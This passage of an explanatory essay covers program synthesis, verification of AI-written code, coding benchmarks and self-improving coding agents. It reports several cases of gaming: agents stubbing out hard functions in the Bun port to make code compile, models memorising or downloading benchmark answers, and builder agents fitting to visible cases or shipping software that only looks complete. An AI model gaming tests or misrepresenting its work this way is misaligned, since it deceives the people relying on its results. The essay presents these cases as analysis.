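Agreement with the real aim is the condition that people most easily overestimate, because a small error rate in the check can do a lot of damage. Suppose a fraction p of the programs that a program writer proposes are really good. The check passes all of these, and it also passes a fraction f of the bad ones. Among the programs that pass, the share that are really good is

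p / (p + f(1 − p))

If half the proposals are good and the check lets through 5% of the bad ones, about 95% of the programs that pass are good. If only one proposal in a hundred is good, the same check gives about 17%. So a check that works well on easy tasks can be nearly useless on hard ones. A program writer that succeeds by trying thousands of candidates needs a much stricter check than one that usually writes a correct program on the first try. The formula also assumes that bad programs pass by luck, but a self-improvement loop can learn to exploit whatever the check misses.

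Wei's main evidence for his law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he says himself, a benchmark that is hard to grade would struggle to become popular, so there are few uncheckable benchmarks to compare with. His explanation, that a neural network learns most when it can make many adjustments that each carry a clear signal, is more convincing. The law also doesn't imply that AI can't do uncheckable tasks, since a model might carry over skills it learned on checkable ones.

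People can also make a task more checkable by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. Better models can help too. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how 12 models from a three-year period did on the same research-reproduction task. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade, so the task would have looked uncheckable. Some office work may look uncheckable now for the same reason.

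### The clerk's job in eight tasks

Suppose the accounts-payable clerk works forty hours a week. The hours below are invented, but a firm could plausibly build the verifiers.

| Task | Hours | Verifier | Time to a verdict | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices into the ledger | 6 | Lines and tax add up to the total; a sample agrees with the scans | Seconds | Yes |
| Matching invoices to orders and deliveries | 10 | Last year's decisions, after someone has corrected the known mistakes | Seconds | Yes |
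| Scheduling payments | 2 | Late fees, lost discounts and overdrafts in a simulated year | Seconds | Yes |
| Reconciling suppliers' monthly statements | 4 | A document accounts for every difference | Minutes | Yes |
| Chasing missing paperwork | 6 | The document arrives | Days | Partly |
| Watching for fraud | 2 | Past frauds that someone discovered, and planted fakes | Seconds, or never | Partly |
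| Settling disputes | 8 | None | Months | No |
| Deciding when to bend the rules | 2 | None | Unclear | No |

The four tasks with a good verifier take 22 hours, or 55% of her week. Another 20% has a verifier that covers only part of the aim, and the remaining 25% has none.

The check on chasing paperwork is objective but incomplete. A program that emailed suppliers ten times a day would probably get the documents, but it would also annoy people the firm depends on. The firm could penalise the program for each extra email, though someone would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

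Fraud detection is harder to check, because last year's records list undetected forgeries as ordinary payments, so a program that catches one is marked wrong. Adding known forgeries to the test records helps, but only with tricks that someone at the firm has already thought of.

The firm can record some results of a dispute, such as how much it finally paid for the valves. But it can't rerun the argument in a friendlier tone to see whether the supplier would have delivered more reliably afterwards. It could let a program practise on simulated suppliers, but somebody would have to check that they react like real ones. If the firm bends its rules by paying a struggling supplier early, it may never find out whether the supplier would have survived anyway.

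Separate checks for each task can also miss problems that a worker notices in the course of doing another task. The clerk may notice a changed bank account because she is reading the invoice to match it. If a program takes over matching, nobody reads the invoice, and the fraud check has to catch such changes without her.

The bookkeeper is a favourable case because so much of her work follows stated rules. The same exercise for a nurse or a sales manager would probably give much less than 55%.

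### Passing the tests and doing the job

Software has some of the best ready-made checks of any occupation, so it offers a good test of how far a check can stand in for the job. A widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems that users or developers reported in open-source projects. Epoch AI explains that a model receives the code and the problem description and writes a patch, or proposed change to the code. The grader then runs a set of tests that failed before the original repair, which should now pass, and a set that already passed, which should still pass.

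METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether the people who maintain these projects would accept patches that pass. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the problems, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and did not tell the reviewers who or what had written each patch.

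The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. On this scale, a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, the automated grader's scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' on average, with a standard error of 2.7, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

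Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and a firm could fairly easily add a style check for those faults. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the reported problem. The tests were supposed to detect these faults but missed them because they covered too little.

Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old, and later models may do better. It is also unclear whether the gap between the maintainers' scores and the grader's is widening. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but this difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR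 counted only models that were the best available at release.

The 68% figure means that maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had once accepted, though they judged around 85% of them to be at least four fifths of the way to acceptable. So even for code, expert verdicts are quite noisy near the pass mark.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can fail a different solution that is just as good. METR checked 27 problems for this and found it in only one, but the sample was small.

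A perfect grader for patches would still cover only part of a software engineer's job. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides the job into deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding means understanding what customers need, writing the specification and planning. Executing means coding and debugging, which he estimates is perhaps a third of the work. Delivering means testing the product, connecting it to customers' systems, maintaining it, and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering are growing as AI shrinks the coding part, and he expects effort in many professions to move from building things to evaluating them.

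His layers only roughly match what can be checked. Much of testing and maintenance already has automatic checks, so program synthesis could also take over part of delivering. Deciding is harder to automate this way because it produces the specification that the checks depend on. In the clerk's office, somebody had to decide that a price difference of 1% was acceptable and 2% was not.

### Getting the specification by asking questions

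A defender of the claim can reply that the program-writing system could decide what the program should do by asking the user questions. Rich and Waters thought any workable system would have to do something like this. Users start with a vague idea and find out what they want by reacting to early versions, so the system has to explain its assumptions and let users correct them.

There is some direct evidence that language models can help people specify what they want, at least on a small scale. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had models interview people about what they wanted, either with open questions or by inventing borderline cases for them to judge. One task, a small specification problem, was to decide which strings of text should count as valid email addresses. The answers were often more informative than instructions or labelled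 examples people had produced without an interview. People also said the interviews took less effort and raised points they hadn't considered.

Borderline cases are especially useful for capturing tacit knowledge because people can judge them without explaining their reasoning. The clerk may not be able to state her rule for part deliveries, but she can look at six awkward invoices and say which ones she would pay. If such an interview took an hour for each of the sixty programs, sixty hours of her time might replace around 2,000 hours of the analysts' time. No experiment described here shows a saving anywhere near that size for a whole job. The interviews in the study were short, and the participants were experts on the subject because they were asked about their own preferences. A clerk can be wrong about what the firm needs, and her mistake would then become part of the specification.

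Questioning also can't supply a judgement that nobody can make. The clerk can say how she would handle a dispute over four missing valves, and a program could learn to handle it her way, but that wouldn't show whether another approach would have served the firm better. Her answers also go out of date. Barstow listed constant change in what the experts knew as a major problem for software developers, and Rich and Waters remark that what users want today is never the same as what they want tomorrow. The system would therefore have to detect when the business had changed and question her again, which a new employee learns to do without being told.

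## How a program is found by search, from examples and with language models

Even with a clear specification and a good check, a program writer has to search a great many programs for one that passes. Suppose a small programming language offers 20 choices at each step, and the program the firm needs is ten steps long. There are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, programs of that length. A computer that tests a million a second would take roughly 119 days to try them all, or six and a half years if the program were one step longer. Methods of program synthesis differ mainly in how they avoid trying most of the candidates.

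### The older methods

The deductive method from 1969 searches for a proof instead of a program. Suppose the specification is that for any two prices a and b there is a number m that is at least as large as both and equal to one of them. To prove this, we show that m = a works if a ≥ b, and m = b works otherwise. This proof, read as instructions, is a program that returns the larger price. Similarly, a proof by induction becomes a loop or a recursive call. But the number of possible proofs also grows very quickly with length, and these systems usually needed an expert's guidance to solve anything beyond small examples.

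In enumeration, a cruder method, the system runs short programs first, then longer ones, and compares their outputs with the examples. It saves most of its time by discarding duplicates. If x + x and 2 × x give the same results on every example, it keeps one and never builds larger programs from the other. The number of candidates still grows exponentially with program length, but more slowly.

FlashFill, the Excel feature that turns "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", works backwards from the output. "Smith" could be fixed text or whatever follows the space in the input. "J" could be fixed text or the input's first letter. FlashFill stores the options for each piece separately instead of listing every combination, so a small data structure can represent an enormous number of programs. Further examples rule out wrong options, and a ranking that favours simple programs then picks one of the remaining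 programs. The search is fast because FlashFill uses a tiny language that can do little except edit text, so no program in that language could match invoices.

Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, starts with a population of random programs and scores each on the examples. It copies the better ones with small random changes, swaps pieces between them, and repeats this for many generations. It works well if a partly correct program is a useful step towards a correct one. Often it isn't, since changing one symbol can make a nearly correct program useless. And if every program in the population scores zero, the scores can't guide the search.

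DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, builds a library of reusable functions. It solves some easy problems by search, finds pieces that several solutions share, and adds each piece to its language as a function that later programs can use in a single step. It also trains a neural network to predict which steps suit a given problem. Suppose five library functions raise the number of choices at each step from 20 to 25 but cut the program from ten steps to four. There are then only 25⁴ candidates, about 390,000, which the computer can test in under half a second. Later solutions can supply more library functions, so gains can build on one another. DreamCoder did this only in small domains such as list processing and simple drawings, on problems its designers had chosen.

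### A search that is guaranteed to work

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a universal search that works on any problem whose answers can be checked. It runs all possible programs in turns, gives each program of L bits a share 2⁻ᴸ of the computing time, and checks their outputs. If some program of L bits finds a correct answer in t steps, including the check, then Levin's search finds one in at most about 2ᴸ × t steps. The factor 2ᴸ does not grow with the problem, so on large problems the search is slower than the fastest possible program by at most a constant factor, even if nobody has thought of that program.

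The guarantee has little practical use because the constant is so large. A 100-bit program is about as long as twelve characters of text. If it needs a microsecond to run, Levin's search could take 2¹⁰⁰ microseconds to find it, about three million times the age of the universe.

In his formula, the share 2⁻ᴸ amounts to a guess about how likely a program is to be the right one, based only on its length. A better search has to replace this guess with a better-informed probability P, and it then takes about t/P steps. A language model supplies such probabilities because it writes a program piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece based on the request and everything written so far. If it gives the right piece a probability of one half at each of ten steps, then P is 1/1,024, and the search needs about 1,000 samples on average, whereas blind search has 10¹³ candidates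 to try.

Longer programs need either much better guesses or a way to repair mistakes. If each step has a 50% chance of being right, a 100-step program takes about 10³⁰ samples. At 99% per step it takes about three, but a 1,000-step program still takes about 23,000. Repair makes a bigger difference. If the system can check each ten-step piece before continuing, the 100-step program takes ten rounds of about 1,000 samples, even at 50% per step. A coding agent works in a similar way when it repeatedly runs and edits its program.

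The arithmetic holds only if samples fail independently. If the model misreads the request, a thousand samples will probably all contain the same mistake. Checking a program piece by piece requires someone who can tell whether the unfinished program is correct so far.

### Whether correct synthesis is too hard in principle

*On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that no such method will make programming obsolete, because generating provably correct code is intractable. It relies partly on Richard Statman's 1979 theorem about a very simple form of synthesis, in which the specification is only a type. The type states what kind of input a program takes and what kind of output it returns. The problem is to decide whether any program in a certain minimal language has that type.

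Statman showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe such problems take exponential time, on the order of 2ⁿ steps for a specification of size n. That is about a billion steps when n is 30 and about 10⁹⁰ when n is 300. The column adds that writing the specification in English can't make the problem easier, because formal specification languages are in effect parts of English. A method that handled every English request would have to handle the hard formal ones too.

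The theorem is sound, but it concerns methods that must succeed on every specification, including the most awkward ones anyone could construct. It also applies to programmers, who produce useful software even though they can't solve all these problems quickly, so a machine could replace them without solving them all.

Firms also rarely prove that their software is correct. They test it, release it and fix what breaks. According to the column, approximate methods exist, but language models will be no more than modest tools for programmers. That prediction now looks dated.

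Without proof, a firm may accept faulty programs, because tests miss some errors. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports another result from METR's study of project maintainers. When automated tests judged the work, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. That length fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work. So intractability doesn't prevent firms from automating work with fallible programs, but it remains an obstacle where a firm needs a guarantee.

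### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the largest jobs that coding agents have done. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

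The agents first translated all 1,448 files, then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. One copy of the model wrote each change, and at least two other copies looked for mistakes in it without seeing the reasoning behind it.

Sumner supervised the agents closely, but he mostly corrected the procedure and left them to correct the code. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, tried the procedure on three files, and monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When they began to undo one another's work, he banned the commands responsible. When they got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, he tightened the reviewers' instructions. Before accepting the result, he checked that the tests were actually running.

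Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* that translating code between languages often needs substantial human oversight. Translating Bun also needed such oversight, but one person was able to provide it.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success. But there is some outside confirmation that the new Bun works. Willison (2026) searched the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that the new Bun is running on very many machines.

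The port was also an unusually favourable job for program synthesis. The old program defined what the new one should do in almost every situation, and its tests, which make over a million checks, worked on both versions. But the tests missed 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary action was inside a debugging check that Rust leaves out of released versions, so it ran during development but not for users.

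Coding agents can also recreate a program without being given its code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents must exactly reproduce the behaviour of 25 existing programs. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks. It rebuilt one program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. No model tested could rebuild the largest programs. The originals are public, so the models may have seen some of the code in training.

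### New work in unfamiliar code

Results are weaker when agents have to add something new to software they don't know. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for real projects and built a grader for each. The median request is 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. With partial credit included, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts.

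The researchers chose the tasks because current models found them difficult, so the scores probably understate how well agents do on everyday requests. They also work for Toptal, a network of freelance engineers, which has a commercial interest in work that still needs people.

Private code may be harder still. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), Alex Gu pointed out that models learn from public code, while every company's code is different. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a benchmark built on code licensed from companies, the best model completed 38.8% of attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks, though, and the model might have scored about the same on public code of equal difficulty.

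The most realistic setting produced the lowest completion rate. In *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, Faisal (2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, which places agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Requirements are scattered among the colleagues and sometimes conflict, so an agent has to find out what to build. Opus 5.5 and Astra passed about 63% of the tests for whether a change works but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Part of this gap could arise because completing an assignment means passing all of its tests. If an assignment had six independent tests and an agent passed each one 63% of the time, it would pass all six only about 6% of the time. Even so, the completion rate is the relevant measure for an employer who needs the whole job done.

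### Why two leading benchmarks lost their standing

All these benchmarks are recent because the previous standards failed in 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the 500-problem benchmark that METR had examined. Engineers audited 138 problems that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

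Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models had been trained on answers to the problems. OpenAI probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. While solving one problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later release of the software had added a certain option, which the hidden tests required although the description didn't.

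OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. By then the rating firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' own histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark that includes test writing, needed new data in July 2026 because models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had begun to look up published fixes with ordinary download tools.

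Faulty tests made models look worse than they were, and memorised or copied answers made them look better, so a rising score could reflect better programming or better access to the answers. The Bun port doesn't depend on these benchmarks, and it is stronger evidence that agents can produce a great deal of working code when the specification is complete.

### Why the best program writers know about more than code

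Opus 5.5 and Astra are foundation models trained on far more than code. If a model needs such broad training to write programs well, it is harder to argue that program synthesis could automate most labour without general intelligence, because a firm that wanted only programs would also get a broadly capable system.

The evidence from models trained on code alone is thin and mixed. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2021 that starting from a general language model sped up the training of Codex, an early code-writing model, but gave no better final results than training from scratch. AlphaCode, a 2022 system from DeepMind, learned almost entirely from public code and contest problems. It generated a very large number of candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the examples, and did about as well as the median entrant in programming contests. However, Meta found in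 2023, when developing Code Llama, that a model learned code better if it started from a general language model.

All three were small by current standards, and the problems were mostly short and self-contained. There seems to be no public comparison at the scale of today's leading models. "Code alone" is also a loose description, since public code contains many comments and instructions in English.

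Broad training probably matters more for some jobs than for others. The Bun port required knowledge of Zig and Rust but very little about the world, because the old program already defined what each function should do. A model trained only on code might have managed it nearly as well. But to handle a request to "flag any supplier invoice that looks wrong", the program writer has to know about credit notes, sales tax and the habits of forgers. Rich and Waters said a pure programming system would lack this kind of business knowledge.

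A fair test would be to train two models of the same size with the same computing power, one on code and one on a broad mix of data, and compare them on both vague requests and detailed specifications. If the code model fell behind only on vague requests, detailed specifications could take the place of broad knowledge, though analysts would need time to write them. The success of broad models doesn't show that programming requires broad knowledge, because a developer who can sell one model for hundreds of uses has little reason to train another just for code.

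General intelligence here means an ability to learn new kinds of work, which is also different from broad knowledge. But the leading program-writing models are improving at this too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test of efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7% on the standard setup it uses to compare models. Even with the lower score, one of the best program-writing models is among the best AI systems at learning unfamiliar tasks, so for now the same systems are developing both abilities.

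### Writing the program once or running a model every time

A firm that already pays for such a model might not need a task program, because it could send every invoice to the model and ask whether to pay it.

Suppose each invoice, with its order and instructions, comes to 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model writes 500 in reply. At Astra's standard price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, each invoice costs 5.5 cents to process. If a program costs $250 to write and almost nothing to run, it becomes cheaper than using the model on every invoice after about 4,500 invoices. A firm with 12,000 invoices a year would reach that point in under five months.

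But having the model read all 12,000 invoices would cost only $660 a year, far less than the clerk is paid for ten hours of matching a week. The price of running a model is therefore a weak reason to prefer programs for tasks like hers. It is a stronger reason when a task recurs millions of times or each case takes the model hours.

Reliability is a better reason. A model that is right 99% of the time would make about 120 mistakes a year on those invoices, scattered unpredictably. A rule-based program might mishandle every credit note until somebody notices, but one repair then fixes them all. The firm can also rerun last year's invoices to check that nothing else has changed.

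The model tends to handle unusual cases better than a program does. If a supplier sends one invoice for two orders with a handwritten discount, a program whose writer never considered this will reject the invoice or, worse, process it wrongly. A capable model has a fair chance of working out what the supplier meant.

Putting a model inside the task program doesn't automatically give the firm this advantage. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build other AI agents that met a stated requirement on cases the builders hadn't seen. The strongest builder scored an average of only 19.1 for creating agents and 31.6 for editing existing ones. Builders often fitted their agents to the visible cases, or delivered software that looked complete but didn't work.

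Many firms will probably combine the two, using a program for ordinary invoices, a model for those the program can't classify, and the clerk for those where the model's confidence is low. If the program handled 95% of the invoices, the model would process 600 a year, at a cost of $33. The weak point is the sorting, because an odd invoice that looks ordinary never reaches the model. Once the same oddity has recurred often enough, the program writer can improve the program by adding a rule for it and testing the rule on the stored cases. Oddities that never repeat stay with the model or the clerk.

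## How systems rewrite their own code, and what they have gained

Since the 1980s, researchers have built systems that rewrite their own code. Several have made large gains on coding benchmarks, usually from a weak start. In nearly all of these systems, people still supply the model, the tests and the rule for choosing which changes to keep.

### Two early designs

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician used heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding something useful, to propose and extend mathematical concepts. In EURISKO, his later program from the early 1980s, the heuristics were pieces of code that the system could edit. A rule such as "if a heuristic rarely helps, make it more specific" could therefore change other rules or itself.

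According to Ren and colleagues, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive heuristics. EURISKO could write new heuristics by itself but couldn't reliably tell which ones were good, so a person had to verify them.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, went to the other extreme and designed a machine that has to prove a change is useful before making it. The machine starts with a program for its task, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, the known facts about the environment, and what counts as success. In his main example, success is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

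u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's lifetime. The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher u than leaving the software unchanged. Once the searcher finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current software, it continues searching for a better rewrite, so before it switches it must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. As far as its axioms can show, it therefore never accepts a small improvement that would prevent a larger one.

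The proof requirement also makes the design impractical. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove, and that a real machine must also ignore those whose proofs take too long to find.

A more ordinary difficulty is that nobody can write axioms for the facts that matter most. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on how the foundation model responds to it, and a tool that suits one setup can confuse the agent in another. No known theory predicts this, so developers have to try the tool to find out.

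### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with one agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This agent has one tool that runs commands and another that displays or overwrites whole files. Each round produces one new agent in five steps.

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is the share of test tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of working "children" it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it.
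2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on its own code. In one important case, the edit replaced the command for overwriting a whole file with one that swaps a single passage, and that refuses to act if the passage is missing or appears more than once. Many later agents descended from that version.
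4. **Test the result.** The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50. On SWE-bench, if it solves more than 40% of these and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts 140 more.
5. **Keep it or discard it.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run met this condition.

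Keeping the worse agents turned out to be useful. Two of the ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents.

### What it gained, and from which part

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. It roughly matched the best hand-designed open-source agent whose score the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but was worse than the best commercial agents. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The researchers also ran the system on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, using a cheaper model, o3-mini, to attempt the tasks. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

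Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. They used a smaller set of Polyglot tasks here, on which the full system went from 14% to 38%. Without the archive, each round edited the latest working agent, and the system reached only 23% on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot. When it kept the archive but always edited the highest-scoring agent, it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30% on Polyglot.

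In another version, the original agent made all the edits, so better agents entered the archive but did none of the editing. This version reached 39% on SWE-bench and 28% on Polyglot, gains of 19 and 14 points, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. By this reckoning, about three fifths of the full system's gain came from ordinary trial and error, and the rest came from letting improved agents do the editing.

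That split is approximate, partly because the full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as the version with a fixed editor. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The scores may also be somewhat too high, because o1 received hidden tests for some of the tasks used for scoring. The researchers inspected the edits and found no sign that agents had memorised answers. They also tested the best agent from each run on the other benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20% for the original, so its improvements carried over less well.

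### Other systems that improve themselves

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had earlier tried something simpler. They wrote a short program, the "improver", that asks a language model for several better versions of some other program, scores them and returns the best. Because the improver is a program too, they could give it its own code to improve. They scored each version of the improver by the average quality of the programs it produced:

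û(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

The improver uses a language model to improve a starting program for a task, as measured by the task's scoring function. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing.

The researchers improved the improver on one task, in which a program has to find a hidden rule in noisy data, and then tested it on five others. On 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, the improved version scored 75% on average, compared with 21% for the original. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, the gain was smaller, from 20.6% to 22.1%. When they replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open model, the improver got worse as the rounds went on.

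*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system that is closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent can edit all of its own code, and the best version so far always makes the next edit. Half of the score used to pick the best version depends on accuracy, and the other half on low cost and speed. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. It improved less on a set of competition-style programming problems, from 65% to 71%.

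The same method brought little improvement on hard mathematics and science questions, which o3-mini could already answer well. The model alone scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science, while the agent built partly around it started at an average of 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids the agent added to itself interrupted the model's reasoning.

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, which, unlike these systems, changes the underlying model. SOAR writes Python programs to solve ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a rule through a few pairs of coloured grids, and the program has to apply that rule to a new grid. For each puzzle, the model writes 3,000 programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the more promising ones. The researchers retrain the model on a selection of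 these attempts, and the retrained model starts the next round.

Most attempts fail, but SOAR can still learn from them. If a puzzle requires turning a pattern clockwise and a program turns it anticlockwise, that program correctly solves a different puzzle whose answers are the anticlockwise patterns. SOAR creates that second puzzle and uses it, with the program as its solution, as a training example.

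A model with 7 billion parameters solved 14% of the test puzzles with search alone and 36% after several rounds of retraining. Four larger models improved from 20–26% to 43–46%, and combining the answers of all five models gave 52%.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses evolutionary search to improve programs for scientific and engineering problems. Pourcel and colleagues point out that it leaves its model unchanged. But its developers also apply it to computing infrastructure, and Robeyns and colleagues note that the results may speed up the training of the model AlphaEvolve runs on. This would be a weak, indirect kind of self-improvement, since faster training doesn't make a model better unless people use the time saved to train it further.

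Later versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine try to waste fewer attempts. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well all its descendants do, because a mediocre agent can be a good starting point. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this rule but changes how it identifies what to fix. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that earlier systems based each edit on a single attempt at a single task. Their system can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, which may show a recurring weakness, or two agents' attempts at the same task, which may show what the better one did differently.

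Liu and colleagues gave both designs the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same starting agent, and a budget of 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, both started at 68.3%; the Huxley version reached 73.3% and the Mendel version 78.3%. On Polyglot, both started at 50.8%; the Huxley version reached 77.9% and the Mendel version 93.2%. The gap on SWE-bench is only three tasks, which could easily be luck. The gap on Polyglot is more convincing, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources allowed them few repeated runs.

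The Polyglot agents were also tested on other coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, the Mendel agent scored 26.7%, the starting agent 16.7% and the Huxley agent 13.3%. A loop can therefore raise the score it selects on while making the agent slightly worse at similar work, although the Huxley agent's three-point drop may be noise in samples this small.

### What each system can change

| System | Can change | Model weights | Benchmark | Selection rule | Compute |
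|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | All its software | Editable, if it has any | Fixed definition of success | Proof of benefit, replaceable only after such a proof | Fixed hardware |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver program | Fixed | Fixed | Partly editable, since the improver picks among candidates | Fixed rounds and model calls |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's code | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed: best version so far | 15 rounds, about $7,000 |
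| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed: score and number of children | 80 rounds, about $22,000 |
| SOAR | The model | Retrained each round | Fixed | Fixed | 6,000 attempts per puzzle per round |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a given problem | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Set by its operators |
| Huxley and Mendel versions | The agent's code | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed: descendants' scores | 200 task attempts and 24 edits in the comparison |

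The selection rule is ordinary code, so in principle an agent could edit it too. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed because testing a new rule means running a whole search with it, and they thought this might need exponentially more computing power. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a system called Dream-RSI instead improves its rule for exploring, by replaying past searches in simulation, and leaves the coding agent unchanged.

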